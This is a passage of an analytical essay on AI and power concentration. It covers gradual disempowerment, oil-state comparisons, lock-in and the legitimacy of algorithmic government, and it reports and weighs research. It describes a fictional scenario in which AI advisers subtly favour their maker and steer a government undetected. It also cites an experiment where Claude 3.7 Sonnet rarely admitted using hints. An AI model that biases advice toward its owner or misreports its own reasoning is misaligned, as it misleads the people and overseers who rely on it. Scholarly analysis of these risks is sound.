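Auditors who report to a company's board, as the White House commitment seems to allow, could expose a disloyal engineer but are much less likely to expose a chief executive who dominates the board. Similarly, an auditor who reported only to the president would be poorly placed to stop the president from seizing power. Auditors would need to report their findings to several bodies with different interests, such as a regulator, the courts and legislators from more than one party.

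Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader planning to seize power would try to remove such protections first. They propose adopting the protections early, while nobody knows who will have the strongest AI. Even a powerful leader then has a reason to agree, because someone else will probably end up in control. A reader objected that leaders who took the risk seriously might instead put their own allies in charge of the AI companies, so that any coup would come from their side. Protections are therefore most likely to last if rival parties help choose the auditors and no single party can dismiss them.

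## Losing influence gradually, and whether it could be regained

Those who control AI systems could gain power over people without a coup or any other plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over institutions because the institutions no longer needed them. Businesses, officials and consumers would each choose AI where it was cheaper or better, and after enough of these choices most people would have little bargaining power left.

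### Why institutions have served people

People keep economies and governments roughly in line with what they want partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for human work and thought has mattered more, and that people overlook this need because it has existed in every society. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has a reason to educate children and keep adults healthy, whether or not its ministers care about them.

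AI could weaken this need in the economy, in culture and in the state at the same time. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Businesses sell coffee because people with wages want to buy it. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of AI, and businesses would produce more of what those owners wanted. Firms that insisted on human oversight might lose to faster rivals. Students who expected AI to take over a profession might not train for it, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

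Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep a harmful idea going even after it ruined its followers. People also pay most of the state's taxes, serve in its police and army, and use their judgment when they apply its laws. AI could replace them in each role.

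Making up for one of these losses can make another worse. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have less and less say, and a worse one, in which AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome, since in a simple model in the paper, wages grow for a while and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced workers' share of income would raise their wages. This is possible because a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more. But the estimate only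 covers income, and workers could earn more while still losing influence.

The theory that people will lose influence gradually is consistent with both rising and falling wages, so it has to be tested some other way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision and how complex legislation becomes. Few governments or companies publish such figures.

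### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a ruler who can sell oil has little financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens would add little to the state's income. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies, but more strongly, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

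But oil states differ greatly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. According to research quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, is therefore wrong to list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

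The researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that autocrats like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that fear. If they are right, future autocrats would have less reason to build welfare states.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in a 2011 study and found that, in general, growing dependence on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Many oil states were poor and badly governed before anyone found oil. Oil states are therefore evidence that a government can neglect its people when it doesn't need their taxes, but weaker evidence that it will.

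### What happens when the tax base moves

An example shows how the incentive would change. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on people's wages and spending. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and four equally large AI companies pay most of the tax. At either time, the government could spend $2 billion on a training programme that would increase the tax people pay by 5 per cent.

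| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | $80bn | $20bn |
| Taxes on the four AI companies | $5bn | $120bn |
| Other revenue | $15bn | $20bn |
| Total revenue | $100bn | $160bn |
| Net return on the training programme | +$2bn | −$1bn |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | about 1% | about 19% |

The programme costs $2 billion. At first it brings in $4 billion and pays for itself, but later it brings in only $1 billion. If the government instead spent the $2 billion on power lines for the AI companies, and this raised their tax payments by 5 per cent, it would collect an extra $6 billion.

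The government in the example is also much richer. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that growth from AI will widen the tax base in this way and pay for more public goods without higher tax rates. The government could easily afford the training programme, but it would no longer have a financial reason to run it.

Voters could still demand the programme and remove a government that refused. But a party that promised to pay for it by raising taxes on AI would risk a company leaving and the government losing $30 billion in revenue. Apart from ministers' sense of duty and any fear of unrest, the government's main remaining reason to serve people who paid little tax would be their votes.

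### Carvalho's account of the politics

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks companies would use this bargaining power. His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes three processes that could greatly amplify AI's effect on politics. He presents them as a worst case and gives no equations or probabilities.

- **Economic concentration.** Governments that want growth and fear China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies buy up suppliers and raise prices for customers who have already replaced their staff. Income tax falls just as more people need welfare, so the government has to strike a deal with the companies over taxes, and they gain a say in what it pays for.
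- **The end of mutual dependence.** Once AI and robots can do the work, the rich no longer need healthy, educated workers. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, and on the wages and purchases those profits fund. If it converted the factory to build robots that farmed its land and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax.
- **A collapse in human skill.** A student who reads that AI outperforms 85 per cent of competitive programmers has less reason to learn programming. The next generation is then less skilled, which makes AI look better still.

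Carvalho accepts that the leading companies would have less power if advanced AI proved cheap to develop and run. But cheap AI would not restore anyone's value as a worker. Breaking up the largest AI companies could therefore lower prices and spread ownership while leaving most people with as little bargaining power as before.

The collapse in skill has the least support. Carvalho's own account of the board game Go suggests the opposite can happen. After an AI program beat one of the best human players in 2016, people studied the machines' moves and changed how they played. In 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting a weakness in it. But Go players play because they love the game and compete against each other, while an accountant whose employer prefers software has less reason to keep practising.

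His remedies include competition policy that accounts for how much of the economy one person or company controls, and national AI systems for democracies outside the United States. He would also choose some legislators at random from the population, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. They would owe nothing to campaign donors, but they would start out knowing little about lawmaking and might rely on AI advisers even more than career politicians do.

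### Advisers that favour their makers

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* shows where such reliance could lead, using an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes.

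The president then proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards the company, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest, because most of those advisers come from Apex or Paradox. By 2035 the companies' executives don't need to seize control outright, though they could.

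In the story, people who might have objected never learn there is anything to object to, because the same company supplies both the advice and the means of checking it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told 80,000 Hours that elections might continue in such a world, with candidates competing to offer the best state handouts while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. Many people would go along with it because they were getting richer.

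Some evidence suggests that a biased assistant can change people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards it. Most had not noticed the bias. But few people have strong views on this question, and the survey came straight after the writing task, so the experiment can't show whether years of biased advice would change how someone votes.

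The weakest part of the Apex story is that nobody finds a second opinion, since rival developers and open-weight models can now provide one. A government could protect itself by taking important advice from at least two suppliers with different owners and publishing their disagreements. It would have to start early, because doing so would achieve little once the suppliers had merged.

### Whether voters could keep their hold on the state

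Norway is the best evidence that a democracy can live partly off a resource and still serve its people. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and the country has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, a working legal system and a critical press when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

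This is encouraging for the rich democracies, which would also have strong institutions before most of the AI money arrived. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and its people still work. It also had an advantage over its oil companies that few governments have over AI companies, because an oil field can't move abroad. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, and the state owns two thirds of the largest producer.

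The right to vote doesn't depend on being economically useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Most British pensioners have stopped working, yet since 2011 governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent, largely because pensioners vote in large numbers. If most adults were out of work, they would be an even larger group of voters with a shared interest in generous support.

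David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that the vote would keep its power. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that democracy came from competition between nations rather than moral progress, and could prove a "brief historical blip". Pensioners, who vote but don't work, are only a partial counterexample, because they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves and whose labour the state still needs. Even so, abolishing elections would be a drastic step that a government couldn't hide. A slower decline seems more likely, in which elections continue but parties can't risk offending the companies whose money the country depends on.

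Taxes and public ownership could give people a claim on AI income that doesn't depend on having a job. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal lawmakers, state governments and AI industry leaders are discussing the idea. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, finds that a tax on robots would miss most of the lasting profit, which goes to the owners of AI software. An ordinary corporate tax would collect almost nothing, because British firms would deduct the licence fees they paid for the software. A levy on AI revenue, similar to Britain's existing tax on digital services, would reach that profit.

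A payment from the state depends on continued political support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needed the legislature's approval like other spending. The next governor won office after promising a full dividend. Alaskans could contest the cut because their votes still counted, so a dividend can supplement political power but can't replace it.

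### How fast AI spreads

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that societies will have much longer to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took about four decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They distinguish what AI can do from what organisations use it for, and expect its use to change over decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much human work to shift towards directing and supervising AI, in which case people would still be needed.

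In software development, AI has already spread faster than electricity did, and the United Arab Emirates hopes to adopt it almost as quickly in government. Hospitals and courts may take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their claim in a November 2025 joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future.

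Slow adoption would give voters time to pass laws while employers and armies still needed them. But it would not defeat the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which assumes no sudden jump in what AI can do. The more important disagreement is over whether supervising AI will remain a real job. If AI becomes better than people at checking AI, human supervisors will face the same competition from AI as other workers.

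Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but leave out the ways people fight back. Workers, voters and politicians respond to what they expect to happen, so serious conflict could begin long before AI can replace most people. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Resistance is most likely to work while strikes can still do economic damage.

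Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that these scenarios still rely on AI that doesn't do what people want. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI assistant, they could ask whether they were losing power and how to prevent that. This would help, but loyal assistants can serve people with opposing interests, and a landlord's assistant may have far more computing power than a tenant's.

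### What lock-in would require

The fifth premise is that the result would be hard to undo. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse for a very long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term future and every realistic way of restoring it. Heavy use of AI does not amount to lock-in. A tax office that had dismissed everyone able to assess a return by hand would be in trouble if its software failed, but it could train new staff within a few years.

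Reluctant enforcers can bring down an established regime as well as stop a coup. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen, who did not shoot, though an automated force might have. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Dictators also die, and their successors can undo what they built. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years, chose Juan Carlos as his successor and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle the regime, and Spain held free elections within two years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent such a change. An institution could store a detailed description of its founder's aims in many places, correct any copying errors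 and have AI systems carry out those aims indefinitely. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or more if it also had enough power to defend itself.

The remaining danger to such a regime would come from outside. The Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, fell in 1979 because Vietnam invaded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if it has a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government would be unusually stable because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. He guessed that one had a 5 per cent chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

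### Why such a regime might still fall

Lasting a thousand years would require an extraordinary degree of safety. If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose the regime's yearly risk of falling is 2 per cent from disloyal insiders and 1 per cent each from a failed succession, a foreign enemy and technical failure, or 5 per cent in total. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI removed every risk except technical failure, the figure would rise to 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the total risk would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single risk the ruler overlooks can prevent lock-in.

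Technical failure would be hard to eliminate. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A police force made up of copies of one AI model could also fail all at once. Comparing the copies would reveal a damaged file, but not a mistake in the original, because every copy would share it. A ruler could use several different models instead, but would have to keep all of them loyal.

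Chips wear out too, and making new ones takes specialised machines and materials from many countries. Until robots can run that whole supply chain, any regime that relies on AI will also rely on workers, who can strike, and on suppliers, who can refuse to sell. A regime whose aims never changed might cope badly with a changing world. Carvalho quotes Edmund Burke, who thought a state unable to change could not preserve itself.

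Every regime that has collapsed depended on people, so we can't tell from history how long one that didn't would last. History does suggest that lock-in is out of reach for now, but the fifth premise doesn't require lock-in. Even if the arrangement were reversible in principle, a country could find it very hard to take back decisions from AI after twenty years in which its officials had lost the skills to make them, its companies had written the rules and its voters had come to depend on payments from the state.

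Governments can make it easier to take authority back from AI systems by planning for it. Britain's Parliament must renew the law governing the armed forces at least every five years, a practice that goes back to its fear of royal armies in the seventeenth century. Legislatures could likewise have an AI system's authority to make binding decisions expire unless they voted to renew it. The vote would mean little if the work could not continue without the system, so each agency would also need enough trained staff to take the decisions back, and practice in doing so.

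## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

A country might keep the staff and the legal power to take decisions back from AI but still leave those decisions to it, particularly if the AI decided well. The sixth premise is that rule by a few people through AI would be wrong even then. It concerns legitimacy, the moral right to make binding decisions, which good results may not provide. For example, an occupying army might run a city's water supply better than the old council did and still have no right to govern it.

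### A city with an excellent administrator

Suppose a private company's AI system decides every benefit claim, permit and fine in a city. Officials used to make 500,000 of these decisions a year and got 40,000 wrong. The system gets 10,000 wrong, and the mistakes no longer fall mostly on the poor. Nobody can follow the system's reasoning, including the company's engineers. The city can't remove the system, because the council signed away that power and the officials who did the work have left.

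A café owner applies to put tables on the pavement, and an AI system refuses. When the owner asks why, the company replies, truthfully, that the system takes thousands of factors into account and is right 98% of the time. If the refusal was correct, has anyone wronged the owner?

Someone who cares only about results would say no. Someone who says yes could blame the system's incomprehensible reasoning, its private owner or the lack of any way to remove it. The city could change any one of these without changing the other two, so we can ask how much each one matters.

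### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher objects to decisions based on reasoning that people cannot understand. He separates this from the more familiar worry that governments and companies collect and use data in secret. Disclosure can address the secrecy, but if the company published its whole model, the café owner would have a file of billions of numbers and still not know the reason for the refusal.

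Danaher modelled his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund had set out in order to reject. It concerns epistocracy, or rule by those who know most:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them, and people should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at recognising these outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
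4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if authority is in the hands of the wise.

Estlund's reply to the would-be ruler was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thought that people subject to a decision must be able to understand and accept the reasons for it, and expertise doesn't guarantee this. Danaher saw that the same temptation exists with software. If a system reaches better outcomes than people do, they have a reason to defer to it, and may end up with decisions they can't understand. His own argument is shorter:

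1. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher supports the first premise by arguing that both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate evidence, and if only procedures mattered, no one could criticize a respectful process that reliably led to disaster. He also sets a fairly high standard for understanding. Taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to look for likely tax evaders, not just know that it looks for them.

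Danaher gave three causes for the second premise. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each program interacts with many others. His example was an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. He feared that public decisions would become similarly hard for people to understand.

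Changes in AI since 2016 partly help his opponents. A language model can explain a refusal in plain words and answer the café owner's questions at length, which few officials had time to do. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25 per cent of the time.

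A city could still require the reasons an AI system gives for a decision to be good enough to justify it on their own. Courts require roughly the same of officials, whose actual thinking they can't inspect either. This requirement would answer much of Danaher's objection, at least where the reasons are short enough for a person to check.

### Why Danaher finds no easy way out

One response is to resist such systems and dismantle them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since they are already widespread, and he thinks it would sacrifice too many of their benefits. A tax office can use algorithms to find evaders whom its overworked staff would miss. Carefully designed software may also treat minorities more fairly than officials who don't notice their own prejudices.

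The alternative is to keep the systems and help people cope with them. Danaher considers four ways of doing this.

- **Human review.** Reviewers can't properly check reasoning they don't understand. If the law allowed only systems that experts could follow, everyone else would depend on the experts, which is Estlund's problem again.
- **Improving the human mind.** Drugs or implants might make people somewhat cleverer, but nowhere near clever enough to follow calculations on billions of pieces of data.
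- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials with their own cameras, but a recording doesn't explain an algorithm.
- **Personal AI assistants.** Danaher cites chess, in which teams of people and computers were then beating either alone. The strongest human players did not make the best partners, because they overruled the computer too often. A café owner who simply trusts an assistant's account of the refusal has not understood it either.

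Danaher concludes, without much hope, that some mixture of review and enhancement might work. But much of ordinary government would also fail the standard that all four remedies fail, because few people understand the tax rules they live under. Danaher accepts this and calls today's dependence on experts a compromise that people should escape if they can.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so standards made for human rulers apply less strongly to them. The first point is persuasive, but the second is little help to the company, because both the company and the council that hired it have duties even if the software has none.

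### The argument from domination

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) sets out the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment, and so the slave has to keep the master happy.

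The company's power over the city fits this definition. The company could retrain the system to refuse permits to its critics, and nobody could punish or replace the company for doing so. It may never do this, but a café owner who needs a permit has a reason not to criticise the company in the local paper.

Hamilton finds domination in everyday algorithms too. He gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because advertisements on a shared device might spoil the surprise. The algorithm has changed what he does without interfering. This case is mild because the private window solves his problem, while a benefit claimant has no similar workaround.

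*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) also starts from Pettit and concludes that automation can make people freer. Even under a democratic law, a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has wide discretion over whom to stop. Software has no will of its own, so nobody needs to flatter it or fear displeasing it. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and a claimant who no longer needs a clerk's goodwill may pass it more easily.

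Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions, however. The people's representatives should put the system in place, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should use only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. They admit that a bank's lending algorithm that met none of these conditions would pass on the bankers' will. The city's system doesn't meet them either. Part of the benefit they describe also depends on people knowing the rules in advance and planning around them, which they couldn't do if the company kept retraining its model.

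Seth Lazar reaches a similar result without Pettit's idea of freedom, which he sets aside because no society could remove every possibility of interference. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. The company does well on the first question and badly on the other two. He draws a comparison with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the platform's decisions about users' posts. Its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures careful, but in his view it has no authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's decision.

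Lazar also imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, so nobody needs to obey a law or fear a punishment. Most theories of authority are about what gives a state the right to issue orders and enforce them, so they would not apply here. But Lazar thinks that whoever chose what the inhabitants can do needs a right to make that choice.

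### Friction and conflicts of value

Michael Livermore, a law professor, worries about AI in government even when an elected body controls it. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), he argues that free government depends on officials who object to orders or carry them out slowly, and on judges who block them. Software does not provide this resistance. He thinks having a human approve each decision would not restore it if the humans were isolated workers clicking a button, because they need to be able to argue with one another and with their superiors.

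Livermore applies this to public procurement, which Albania says it will assign to its AI minister, Diella. He accepts that corruption may justify more automation. But officials who award contracts can also respond to local needs and build alliances that challenge the governing party, and software designed to stop favouritism might also stop them from doing so.

His argument is strongest where a leader gives an order that people ought to refuse, and weaker for routine decisions, because delay helps whoever can afford to wait. For example, a slow permit office is more likely to give way to a property developer's lawyers than to a café owner.

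Politics also requires choosing between values. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be reconciled. It criticises an AI tool that helped groups find common ground, because the designers had decided beforehand that agreement was the goal.

Such a choice is easy to miss when a system is described as accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. On a strict setting, the software catches 900 of them and wrongly accuses 2,000 honest people. On a lenient setting, it catches 600 and wrongly accuses 200. The strict setting therefore adds six false accusations for each extra fraud it catches, and arithmetic can't settle whether that is too many.

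"Fair" raises the same difficulty. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that two reasonable ideas of fairness usually conflict. One is that a given risk score should mean the same chance of fraud in every group. The other is that the average score of honest people should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of dishonest people. If fraud is more common in one group, no score can meet both conditions unless it predicts perfectly.

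An elected council could make these choices and let software apply them. The argument from values is therefore a reason for people to set the goals and revise them when unexpected cases come up, but it does not show that an official must decide every claim.

### Whether good results are enough

The company could reply that the whole point of an administration is to get decisions right. Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to a better AI as a duty, once it was reliable. He doubts that the usual appeal to equality defeats this argument, because an AI ruler, unlike a dictator, would not live among its subjects as their superior. People's interest in seeing the laws as their own work might still count against AI rule, but Lechterman is unsure how important this interest is and suspects that many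 people would trade it for a large reduction in injustice.

Unlike his imagined ruler, which follows its own judgment, the city's system belongs to a company. The company's executives can change the rules for everyone else, so the objection from equality applies to them in full. The city knows that the system is better than its officials because it could compare their decisions, but ten years after the officials left, the company would be the main source of information about the system's accuracy.

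Another reply is that human officials are also opaque, and often arbitrary. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building. Neither judge's written reasons could have explained that gap. This reply works well against Danaher, but less well against the objection about domination. A harsh judge decides only some of the cases, and an applicant can appeal to someone who thinks differently. If one model decided every case, its faults would affect every applicant.

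Suppose the elected council had approved the system, could cancel the contract with a year's notice and kept enough trained staff to take over, and the café owner could appeal to an independent tribunal. The system's reasoning would be as hard to follow as before, but nobody would have power over the city with impunity. This looks about as legitimate as much of what democracies already do. Doctors similarly prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it helps and patients can stop taking it.

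If that is right, the sixth premise is true of the original city mainly because nobody can remove or overrule the company. Opacity makes matters worse by hiding abuse and error, but it isn't enough to make the system illegitimate. The tribunal matters as well as the council's vote because a majority may accept a 2 per cent error rate when the errors affect other people.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

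Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show what can happen when people can't effectively contest a decision. Robodebt, which averaged people's yearly income, affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent, and the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. A royal commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the scheme was linked to several suicides.

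People who received a demand had to prove they did not owe the money, often with payslips several years old. Some won, and from 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, the rulings weren't published, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

Compensation took much longer. Victims received about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court of Australia judge approved another A$475 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment's summary calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". SBS reports that about 125,000 claimants will share the new money, an average of A$3,800 each.

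The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who had missed a signature or a small payment could have to repay a whole year's childcare benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases helped choose which claims to check, and a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials checking claims were not told why the model had picked a case.

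The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least 30,000 euros, so the minimum payments total more than 1.2 billion euros.

Neither case is good evidence about how accurate modern AI would be. Robodebt used simple division, whereas a current model could easily detect that someone had worked for only half the year. The harshest Dutch rule, repayment of the full amount, came from officials' reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Livermore's friction was present too, but it failed when managers set aside a 2017 warning from Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, that parents had been treated wrongly and should be compensated.

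The cases are better evidence about whether people can contest decisions. Anyone who saw how Robodebt worked could explain the mistake in a sentence, yet it still took over four years to stop. A mistake inside a large model would be harder to find. It might also affect each person differently, and then victims would struggle to bring a joint claim like the Australian one, which depended on everyone having been subject to the same error.

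### The right to human review

European law has given people some protection against automated decisions since a 1995 directive, which Danaher discusses. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that national or EU law permits. Under the first two, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that permits automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but governments have some freedom to choose them.

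People can also ask for an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used the data, and that a complicated formula was not enough.

The word "solely" weakens the article, because an organisation can avoid its rules by having someone approve each result. EU regulators say this person must have real authority to change the decision, but the Polish job-centre clerks had that authority and hardly ever used it. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies make faulty systems look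 safe.

Danaher's objection that reviewers can't follow the algorithm is less damaging than it seems. Someone can review the café owner's refusal by looking at the pavement, without understanding the software.

The harder problem is that the reviewer may make more mistakes than the system. Suppose a reviewer gets 8 per cent of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the system gets 2 per cent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer rechecks every decision, the system will be right in 81 per cent of their disagreements (0.98 × 0.08 against 0.02 × 0.92). Always accepting the reviewer's answer would therefore raise the error rate from 2 per cent to 8 per cent.

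Appeals are different because people are more likely to complain when they know a decision is wrong. If a third of appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer will be right in 85 per cent of disagreements with the machine. Review therefore works best when people can easily ask for it and the reviewer decides before seeing the machine's answer. But it still corrects only one decision at a time. The café owner might get a permit through Article 22, but the city can't use it to remove the company.

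### What people say they would accept

Support for AI decision-makers depends heavily on what people are asked. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an AI with access to their data. According to Lechterman, support was 51 per cent among Europeans, more than 75 per cent among Chinese respondents, 40 per cent among Americans and 31 per cent among Britons.

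Recent surveys that ask about particular decisions find much less enthusiasm. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. Between 45 and 54 per cent did not want AI used in those decisions at all. A spring poll by YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions and unbiased decisions. Only 23 per cent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for ethical decisions, and 32 per cent did for unbiased ones.

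The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when it asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them, and 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Most respondents (65.8 per cent) said AI should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. Most of the sample were under 35 and all were online, so the figures don't represent the world's population.

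Small changes in the wording of such questions may change the answers a great deal. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 per cent of people, not 37, thought AI could make better decisions than their *local* elected representatives. A person can also believe this out of contempt for the local council, without wanting to be ruled by AI. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found, in three survey rounds in 2025, that people trusted chatbots to act in their interests but did not trust the companies that make them.

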